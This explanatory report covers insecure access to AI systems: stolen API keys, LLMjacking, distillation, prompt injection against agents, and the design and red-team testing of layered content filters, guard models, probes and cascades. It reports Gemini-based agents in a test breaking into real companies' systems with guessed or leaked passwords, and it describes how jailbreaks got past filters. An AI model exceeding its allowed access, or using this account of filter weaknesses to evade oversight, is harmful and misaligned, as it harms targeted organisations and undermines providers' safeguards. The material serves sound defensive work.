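# Layered content filters and behavioural limits as protection against insecure access to AI systems

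## What counts as insecure access to an AI system, and what kinds of control exist?

Most people who use a large AI model reach it over the internet, while the model runs on its provider's computers. They either log in to an account or have a program send an API key, a long secret string that works like a password for software. Access to such a system is insecure when a person or program can get something out of it that the provider or account owner did not mean to allow. The traditional controls are passwords, keys and lists of approved users. Providers now also use guardrails, which check or limit what goes into the model, what comes out of it, and what it may do with other software.

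"Insecure" access here includes break-ins, but also misuse and unrequested actions that occur while access controls are working correctly. For example, a customer with a valid account can ask for help with a crime, or an AI agent (a system that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal) can delete files that nobody asked it to delete.

### What there is to protect

The most obvious thing to guard is the model's capabilities. The developer Anthropic gave about 50 companies preview access to Mythos, a model with a reputation for finding security holes in software. Reports of unauthorised access followed within about a month, according to National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026). Even ordinary models are worth guarding, because anyone who holds the access key can use computing time at the owner's expense.

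The model itself can also be stolen. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies that file can run it without any of the provider's filters. The news site SiliconANGLE reports that one healthcare organisation lost a proprietary model and drug research to a group that threatened to publish both unless the organisation paid. Someone with legitimate access can also copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of prompts and training a second model to imitate the answers. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* describes one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini reveal its reasoning. A single prompt of that kind does the provider almost no harm, but the harm adds up over many prompts.

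Finally, if a model is connected to other software, people can use it to reach whatever that software holds, such as mailboxes, customer records, payment systems, and the keys to other services. A chatbot with no connections can only produce text, so this risk grows with each tool its owner connects.

### Four cases

In March 2026 a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of it, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, so for several days anybody on the internet could reach it. According to METR (2026), an intruder asked one of the agents for its API key and spent three weeks running publicly available models on METR's account. The usage was worth about $600,000, although the model's developer had given METR the credits for free.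 Nobody noticed because METR's staff were used to enormous volumes and spurious error messages, their dashboard did not show the rate-limited requests to everyone, and there was no bill to alert them.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets where criminals trade in stolen access to AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports charges that in some cases exceeded $100,000 in one day and reached up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. One attacker, who supplied stolen keys to a resale service named Jet Night, made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so some of its subscribers may only want the discount. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking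 is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Google expects criminals to prioritise stealing AI access over hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

A legitimate customer who uses their own key to ask for something harmful poses a different problem, which lies in the request rather than the access. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. State-backed hackers now rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This case is hard in large part because salespeople and journalists also routinely research companies and their staff.

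In the third case an agent goes beyond its task. Sometimes the agent does this through its own error. In May 2026, during a test that the security firm Irregular ran, agents based on Gemini got into the systems of real companies. An account on Simon Willison's weblog has the model guessing passwords until one worked in one instance, and using credentials it found in a public repository in two others. Google said that the model stopped each time it worked out that the company was real. (To the companies on the receiving end, this agent was itself a stranger with a stolen key.)

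Attackers can also misdirect an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, which is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email with hidden instructions that cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware. It also describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains that access and can approve payments. Security practitioners call such an agent a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted party that does for an outsider what the outsider could not do directly.

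The last case is a professional whose legitimate request resembles misuse. A security engineer asks for a working attack on her own company's server to check whether last week's repair holds. Her prompt may be identical to one from the hackers above. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) compares a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which anyone can turn into a weapon, and adds that a user's intent is often hard to discern and may shift over time. METR, an evaluator, also belongs in this group. It holds keys to models without their production safeguards, and it ranks those keys as more sensitive than keys to public models. That ranking seems right, because a key that a provider has freed from filters for a trusted expert is among the most valuable a stranger could steal, and attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's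 systems in a sustained campaign in May 2026.

### Who may do what

Authentication checks that users are who they claim to be, using a password, a key or a code sent to a phone. Authorisation determines what they may do once the system has identified them. A stolen key defeats authentication and undermines authorisation too, because the system gives the thief the owner's permissions. Strong passwords don't always help. After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. Help Net Security describes a group that tricked people into handing over active tokens, which let it bypass both the password and the second login step.

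Organisations usually define roles, such as "accountant" or "support agent", attach permissions to each role and assign people to roles, rather than writing permissions for each person. A finer method uses attributes, which are facts about the request as well as the requester. Under the definition that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) wrote for US federal agencies, the system checks attributes of the subject (who asks), the object (what they want to reach), the operation and, in some cases, the environment against a written policy. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, a copy of an entry in the US government's catalogue of security controls, gives examples: job function for the person, "read" or "delete" for the action, and time of day and location for the environment.

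Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. It limits what a thief can take, though it doesn't prevent the theft. The METR researcher whose server leaked had no access to sensitive data or to the sensitive keys, so the intruder got public models and a lot of free computing, and METR found no compromise beyond that one key. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives two everyday examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

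### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

None of the rules so far involve reading what the user wrote. For that, providers use classifiers, models that score a text or an action for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. Among the tools that François and colleagues catalogue are Llama Guard, a language model that checks both the prompts and the answers of another model, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, threats and sexually explicit content. (How such filters work inside, and in what order providers chain them, is a longer story.)

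Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request or sends it for a further check. Any threshold produces both false positives (harmless requests that the filter flags) and false negatives (harmful requests that it misses).

An invented example shows the trade-off between missing harmful requests and flagging harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless requests, which is 999. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flags are correct, because harmless requests are so much more common. At a higher threshold, the classifier flags just 0.1% of harmless requests, about 100, but catches only 60 harmful ones. Nearly 38% of the flags are now correct, but 40 harmful requests get through instead of 10. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the classifier separates the two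 groups perfectly. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed request could do, so the answer is different for a spam joke and a nerve agent.

Outsiders often can't examine this trade-off themselves. François and colleagues point out that some commercial services don't return probability scores, and some standard measures of a classifier's accuracy can't be calculated without them.

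### Static and dynamic

A static access rule sets in advance who may use what, while a dynamic control depends on the content, context or history of each request. A rough test is whether every decision could be listed beforehand. This is possible for rules based on roles, such as one that lets accountants open the payroll table but not support agents. It is impossible for a content filter, because nobody can write down every prompt that people might send.

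Many controls fall between static and dynamic. CyberDefenders' *Attribute-Based Access Control (ABAC)*, a training company's glossary entry, gives the example of a contractor who logs in to a finance application at two in the morning, from a personal laptop, in a country where the company does no business, and asks to export the payroll table. The password and role are valid, so a system that checks only roles would allow the export, while one that checks attributes such as time and location would refuse it. That refusal seems static because someone wrote the rule about hours and locations in advance, but the outcome depends on facts that exist only at the moment of the request.

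It is more useful to classify controls by what their decisions depend on than by when their rules were set, since nearly all rules, including a classifier's threshold, are set in advance. Controls then fall along a scale. At one end, the decision depends only on who is asking and for what. Further along, it also depends on the circumstances (time, device, place), then on the wording of the request, and then on the account's recent activity.

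How often the software checks permissions also matters, because a policy with many conditions is no better than a fixed list if the software consults it only once. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent receives its permissions at start-up and the system never checks them again, so an attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can use sensitive account functions.

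### The path of one request

These controls act at different points between a user's input and its real-world effects, and each uses different information.

| Control | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| Identity check | The key or login, the role, and perhaps the device, time and place |
| Input filter | The text of the prompt, before the model answers |
| The model's trained refusals | Everything in the conversation so far, including documents and tool results |
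| Output filter | The answer the model has written, often alongside the prompt |
| Action check | The action an agent is about to take, and the permissions it holds |
| Later review of records | Many requests over days or weeks, after the fact |

Trained refusals differ from the other controls in the table because they are behaviour the developer trained into the model, not separate software. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and warns against relying on any one mechanism.

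The four cases can be detected at different points on this path. A stolen key passes the identity check, and if the buyers of the resold access ask harmless questions, the filters won't catch them either. The theft does show up in the volume of calls, 17 a second, if someone checks the records. Some thieves know this, and one group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A harmful customer also passes the identity check, so stopping the misuse depends on the filters and refusals. Distillation is an exception, because the pattern across thousands of prompts matters more than any single prompt.

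When an agent reads a poisoned email, the malicious text enters after the user's prompt, so a filter that checks only the prompt will miss it. A check on the agent's actions may then be the last chance to stop a download or a payment. The logs can also be misleading. In the procurement scenario, they show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do.

The security engineer's case is the reverse. The filters flag a request they should allow, while the identity check holds the facts that would clear her (who she is, who employs her and whose server it is). Unless someone builds a way to pass those facts to the filter, it can use only the text of her request.

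## How does a layered content filter decide what to block?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why they should never mix bleach with other cleaning products. The question is reasonable, but any honest answer will mention poisonous gas. A provider with a full set of filters checks this exchange several times, usually starting with the check that needs the least computation. Fixed rules search for words and patterns, a guard model compares the text with a written policy, and other classifiers check the answer as the main model generates it. This example is a composite, since providers differ in which checks they use and in what order.

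### Words, patterns and lists

A rule that blocks any text containing "poisonous gas" takes almost no computation to run and gives the same result every time. It would also block the answer to the bleach question and news reports of chemical accidents that use the phrase, and it would miss a dangerous request worded differently. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the filter that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. They consider rule-based filters predictable, but hard to maintain across many different agents and weak against attacks that are new or depend on context.

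Uber's system uses lists that describe the meaning of requests. An allowlist describes the kinds of request that the agent is meant to handle. A blocklist describes known attacks and, if the operator wants, harmless requests that are off topic, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. An allowlist alone blocks too many unforeseen but legitimate requests. A language model writes the first version of the allowlist by going through the agent's code, tools and prompts and inferring what people might reasonably ask of it. The filter then runs in "shadow mode", scoring real traffic without blocking anything, and legitimate requests that the allowlist lacked go into the next version.

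On Uber's own benchmark, this raised accuracy from 85.7% for a generic language-model filter to 95.9%, and cut the share of requests that the filter wrongly approved from 25.0% to 4.7%. Detection of off-topic requests rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. That improvement is useful for a ride-booking assistant but less relevant to a general-purpose chatbot, where almost nothing is off topic.

### Guard models and written policies

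Llama Guard, Meta's model for checking another model's prompts and answers, set the pattern for guard models in 2023, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). The guard model receives the conversation and a list of harm categories, and writes either "safe" or "unsafe" with the categories that the text violates. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces categories from Llama Guard 4, which include non-violent crimes, sexual crimes and hateful content, each with a one-line rule. A good guard model should let the bleach question through, because it processes the whole sentence rather than one alarming phrase.

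Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and the Allen Institute's WildGuard apply the same design to different base models. Most guards of this type have 1 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), although *RePolicy* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4 at 12 billion. They need a graphics processor to respond quickly, and on an ordinary processor one check can take seconds. Among other open models, PolyGuard covers 17 languages, according to *TRACE* (2026), and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs a model of 0.8 billion parameters for routine checks with one of 4 billion that can recheck borderline cases.

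A guard model may not work reliably as downloaded. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six guard models on three sets of jailbreak data without further training, and judged that approach unreliable across tasks.

Older classifiers learn a policy from thousands of examples that people have labelled under it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). If the policy changes, somebody has to retrain the classifier. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes both the policy and the text as inputs, and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. An operator who decides that questions about household safety are fine can add a sentence to the policy, and the model will apply it from the next request on. The policy can also cover topics other than safety. For example, a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating.

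gpt-oss-safeguard is flexible, but OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and that its reasoning takes time and computing power. In *PAM* (2025), an outside comparison of moderation filters, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 0.69 and 0.93 on seven test sets, where 1 would be perfect, so it can work much better on some kinds of content than on others.

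Several groups have tried to shorten the reasoning. *LPG* (2026) restricts the guard model to a fixed routine. The model identifies what the user intends, picks out the few policy items that could apply, checks the request against them, and gives a verdict as brief as "unsafe, policy 3". In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA limited the length of the reasoning and trained models that can switch it on or off for each request.

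OpenAI avoids most of this computation by reasoning about only some of the text. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out text on the topic, and a larger internal model called Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it. The small classifiers are designed for high recall, which means missing as little relevant text as possible and accepting many false alarms. Safety reasoning still took up as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches. OpenAI sometimes runs the slow check alongside the answer so the user doesn't have to wait, and can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe.

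### Chaining the checks together

Companies that build on somebody else's model have to connect these checks themselves. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, lets them do this with programmable "rails", each of which checks an input or output and can allow, block or transform the text. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe self-check rails that run in the order the developer lists them and stop as soon as one blocks. Another engine in the toolkit can run checks for content safety, topic and jailbreaks in parallel. This saves time when everything passes, which is the usual case, but running the rails in order saves computing power when an early one blocks.

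A developer also has to decide what happens when a check breaks. A filter "fails open" if a malfunction lets the text through, and "fails closed" if it blocks the text. Version 0.24.0 of the toolkit made output rails fail closed when they check an answer as it is being streamed. It also stopped the software from counting a check as passed when it couldn't interpret the guard model's response.

### Constitutional Classifiers, first version

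Anthropic has published more about its filters than most developers have, including descriptions of two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. These are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic is specifically worried about a universal jailbreak, which would let an amateur get reliable answers to one question after another while trying to build a weapon.

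The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example from chemistry in which explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, so the bleach question is fine, but content about purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. Listing permitted content matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden content could learn to flag chemistry in general.

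The classifiers never receive the constitution during use. Anthropic turns it into training data in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions across all the categories, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
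3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones, and Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text.

Two classifiers then learn from this data, an input classifier for prompts and an output classifier for answers. The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. At every token (a word or piece of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A late flag is less useful than an early one because the user may have already read the first half of the answer. The system also can't reverse a mistaken flag.

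Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many ordinary requests to be practical.

The overhead figures that people usually quote come from a later version of the classifiers, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. When Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, it refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human effort were therefore spent on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants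 in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

### Checking the answer together with the question

In the first version, the output classifier received the answer without the question, so it could miss harm in an answer whose meaning depended on what the user had asked. The input classifier made its decision before there was an answer, so it could not take the answer into account.

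In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It still checks the prompt by itself first, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens, each time in the context of the whole conversation. Anthropic didn't need to train a new classifier because its existing input classifier worked well in this role.

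In tests with human attackers, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half. Compute for the safeguards rose by 50%, because a larger model now had to process every answer. (The attacks that evade filters also tend to make the protected model worse at its job. Two that Anthropic tried cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. This is only partial comfort, since the gap between those two figures suggests that attackers could find cheaper disguises.)

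### What a cascade saves

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Anthropic's next system was a cascade in which a small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the final decision. The small classifier could raise many false alarms because each one only triggered a second check, which users didn't notice.

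The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, then 100 exchanges cost:

- first stage: 100 × 1/3 = 33.3 units
- second stage: 10 × 1 = 10 units
- total: 43.3 units, compared with 100 for running the large classifier on everything

The first stage therefore accounts for 33.3 / 43.3, or about 77%, of the total, because it runs ten times as often as the second stage, though it uses less compute each time. Escalating fewer exchanges would save little, since the total would fall only from 43.3 to 33.3 even if the small classifier escalated none. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

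Anthropic reports that this system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Only part of that reduction came from the cascade, because the company had also moved to a newer large classifier that by itself used about three times less compute.

### The probe

A language model computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers before it produces the next token. These numbers are its activations, and the provider has to compute them anyway. A probe is a tiny classifier that takes them as its input. In the simplest form, a linear probe, each activation gets a fixed weight, and the probe adds up the weighted values and a constant:

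score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, a positive score to a higher probability, and a negative score to a lower one.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because there is no second language model to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

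A probe that scores every token can easily misfire, so Anthropic made two changes to the probe's training. One is smoothing, which averages the score at each position over the last 16 tokens. Suppose the word "gas" in the bleach answer scores +8 while the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The average is (8 − 30) / 16, or about −1.4, so the one high score doesn't count as harmful. In live use, the software instead keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

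The other change is to how training corrects the probe's errors. Training labels apply to whole exchanges, but harm often begins partway through. For example, two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. An ordinary training method labels that paragraph "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, which pushes the probe towards giving it a useless 50% probability of harm.

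Anthropic's method multiplies the error at each position by a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's own score there. A position with a score of +3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with −4. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the dangerous part a high one. But training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer, which is appropriate because one false alarm in live use ends the answer.

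Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks. When it used activations from every layer, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as good as the large one, but it flagged more harmless science questions. Results on these recordings somewhat overstate how well any new filter works, because the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

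Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because the scores were averaged over the whole prompt. If 20 tokens in a 20,000-token prompt are harmful, the average hardly changes. To fix this, they used the highest-scoring tokens instead.

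Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt passes if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and the system treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a full language model. The cascade made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The probes check only prompts, not answers, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

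### The final score

Anthropic's January 2026 system puts these parts together. The probe follows every exchange as the model generates its answer. If its score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens. If the score goes above it, a larger exchange classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Say that the bleach answer gets a probe score of 2, and that this is enough to trigger the second stage. The larger classifier gives it −3. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a blocking threshold of 0 the answer continues and the user notices nothing. If the classifier had given it 1, the final score would have been 1.55 and the answer would have stopped. (These scores and thresholds are made up.)

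Unlike Google's probe, Anthropic's can't block anything without the second stage. Its score still contributes to the decision after escalation, whereas in the earlier cascade the decision depended only on the larger classifier. Anthropic kept the probe's score because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes, which makes a second layer useful.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, 100 exchanges take about 5.5 units on the scale above, compared with 43.3 for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report this as an eightfold saving.

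### How well the four systems did

For each system, Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
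|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues give no total hours for the other three, so the number of attempts is the only measure of effort available for all four.

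The drop in compute is large and plausible. The 3.5% in the table is relative to the older safeguards, and Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would take about 1% extra compute in total.

The improvement in security is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were as weak as the separate classifiers, the first system in the table, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it were as weak as the two-stage cascade, that chance would be nearly 50%. So the final system is probably more secure than the separate classifiers, but there is too little data to tell whether it is more secure than the cascade. The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum reward before testing the last two systems, and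 the systems didn't all guard the same model.

No attack in the bounty programme on the final system got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The same was true of the cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A clean bounty result therefore means that the participants didn't find a universal jailbreak, and a better-equipped group may still find one.

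Refusals didn't fall at every step either. The final system refused 0.050% of real traffic, compared with 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade. The probe's tendency to flag harmless science may be part of the reason. Anthropic announced an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. These rates are averages over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology or chemistry, so a working chemist would presumably meet refusals much more often.

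The developer ran all of these tests itself, and they cover one domain of harm. This kind of filter suits weapons questions better than cybersecurity, because ordinary users rarely need anything close to the forbidden weapons material, while users like the security engineer who tests her own company's server may need material close to what a cybersecurity filter forbids.

### After the filter fires

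A filter can pass a flagged request to another model instead of blocking it. When a classifier flags a biology question sent to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers it as a "fallback". For cybersecurity, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign, so that the system doesn't have to treat all cybersecurity requests alike.

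Anthropic's biology filter was too strict, so the company spent several weeks rewriting its rules with internal and outside experts, then retrained and retested it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. With a guard model that takes its policy as an input, a developer could have tried each new wording within minutes, but every request would have required extra reasoning.

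Anthropic's newest layer runs after the answer is complete. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, asking Claude to assess whether the conversation involved anything harmful. Claude returns the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to process the instruction and write a few words of output.

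On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they exclude harm that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be too high for a filter that blocks, since it is 20 times the final Constitutional Classifier's refusal rate. It is workable here because, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment only marks conversations for further investigation, while the real-time classifiers do the blocking. The article adds that self-assessment may miss users who deliberately try to get around it.

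## How much protection does each extra layer add?

Companies stack filters because they expect one filter to catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and they used it long before AI. A nuclear plant has surveillance systems and emergency plans as well as a reliable reactor, so that one failure doesn't become a disaster. The usual picture is a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where something gets through only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this picture to AI and defends layering on the grounds that no single technique is safe enough alone. The argument depends on the filters having different weaknesses, because ten filters that all have the same weakness protect little better than one.

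Although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", several groups measured this in 2026. Their results are less encouraging than the simple arithmetic suggests.

### Two filters and one request

Suppose 1,000 harmful requests reach a provider with two filters. Each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and the provider blocks a request if either filter flags it. The first filter misses 100 requests. If the filters' errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, the second filter misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the harmful requests get past both.

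Now suppose that whatever disguises a request from the first filter usually disguises it from the second as well, so that the second filter misses 60 of the 100 requests that the first one missed. Then 6% of harmful requests get through. The second filter still misses 100 of the 1,000 overall, but 60 of those are requests that the first filter also missed, and the other 40 are among the 900 that the first filter caught. Testing each filter separately would not reveal how much their misses overlap.

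The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

The vertical bar means "given that". A third filter adds another factor, the probability that it misses a request given that the first two missed it. A provider can multiply the filters' overall miss rates only if their errors are independent.

The second filter reduces risk by 9 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second. A correlated filter therefore still adds protection, as long as it catches anything the first one missed.

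Researchers usually report correlations rather than conditional probabilities. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same quantity with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. When both are 0.1, the square root is 0.09, so a joint miss rate of 0.06 means a correlation of (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

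### The price in false alarms

When any one filter can block a request, adding a filter can stop more harmful requests but can also block more harmless ones. Suppose two filters each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.999², or 0.1999%, almost twice as many as one filter alone. If they tend to flag the same harmless requests, the total is closer to 0.1%. The second filter may add little protection, however, if it misses the same harmful requests as the first.

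The provider could instead block only when both filters agree. This nearly eliminates false alarms, but a harmful request gets through if either filter misses it.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 0.1% |
| Either can block, independent errors | 1% | 0.1999% |
| Either can block, second misses 60% of the first's misses | 6% | 0.1% to 0.2%, depending on overlap |
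| Both must agree, independent errors | 19% | 0.0001% |
| Both must agree, second misses 60% of the first's misses | 14% | 0 to 0.1%, depending on overlap |

A simple cascade follows the "both must agree" rule because the second classifier only checks requests the first has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first misses. If two filters each independently miss 10% of harmful requests, a cascade of them would miss 19%, nearly twice as many as the second filter would miss if it checked everything. A cascade saves computing power, but it doesn't add protection the way a second independent veto does.

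To avoid losing much protection, the first stage needs a threshold low enough that slight suspicion sends a request to the second. If the first stage misses 1% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or 10.9%, which is barely worse than the 10% the second filter would miss alone. The extra false alarms matter little, since they only trigger the second check. Anthropic set the first threshold of its earlier cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from its own tests.

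Anthropic's later system softens the rule by combining a probe's score with a classifier's. If an exchange reaches the second stage, a very high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards harmless. An exchange that the probe misses still never reaches the second stage.

### Do real filters fail together?

The best evidence for mixing different kinds of filter around a chatbot comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues scored recorded attacks with several filters, and found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. When they averaged the scores within each pair, two external classifiers did modestly better than either alone. The probe and one external classifier did substantially better than either alone, and also beat the pair of external classifiers, which takes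 more compute to run. Every combination had the same 0.1% refusal rate on a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the gain didn't come from flagging more of them.

The probe and the classifiers learned from similar data, so the likely reason is that the probe takes the protected model's activations as input while the classifiers process text. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same recordings they used to score it. This inflates every pair's score a little, though equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

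Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on AI agents' actions missed the same dangerous action, such as a command that deletes a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 written rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. Of the 59 actions that one judge missed, the other also missed 29, about half, which is not far from the pessimistic example above.

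On their own, the written rules missed 13.4%, slightly more than those judges did. But the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, compared with the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. In the invented example, the provider runs two layers, but a joint miss rate of 6% makes them equivalent to log 0.06 / log 0.1, or 1.22 independent layers. When Yang counted only outright blocks as catches, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together to 1.65. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies raised the number only slightly. A DeepSeek model paired with judges from other developers scored 1.26 to 1.34, compared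 with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs from a single developer.

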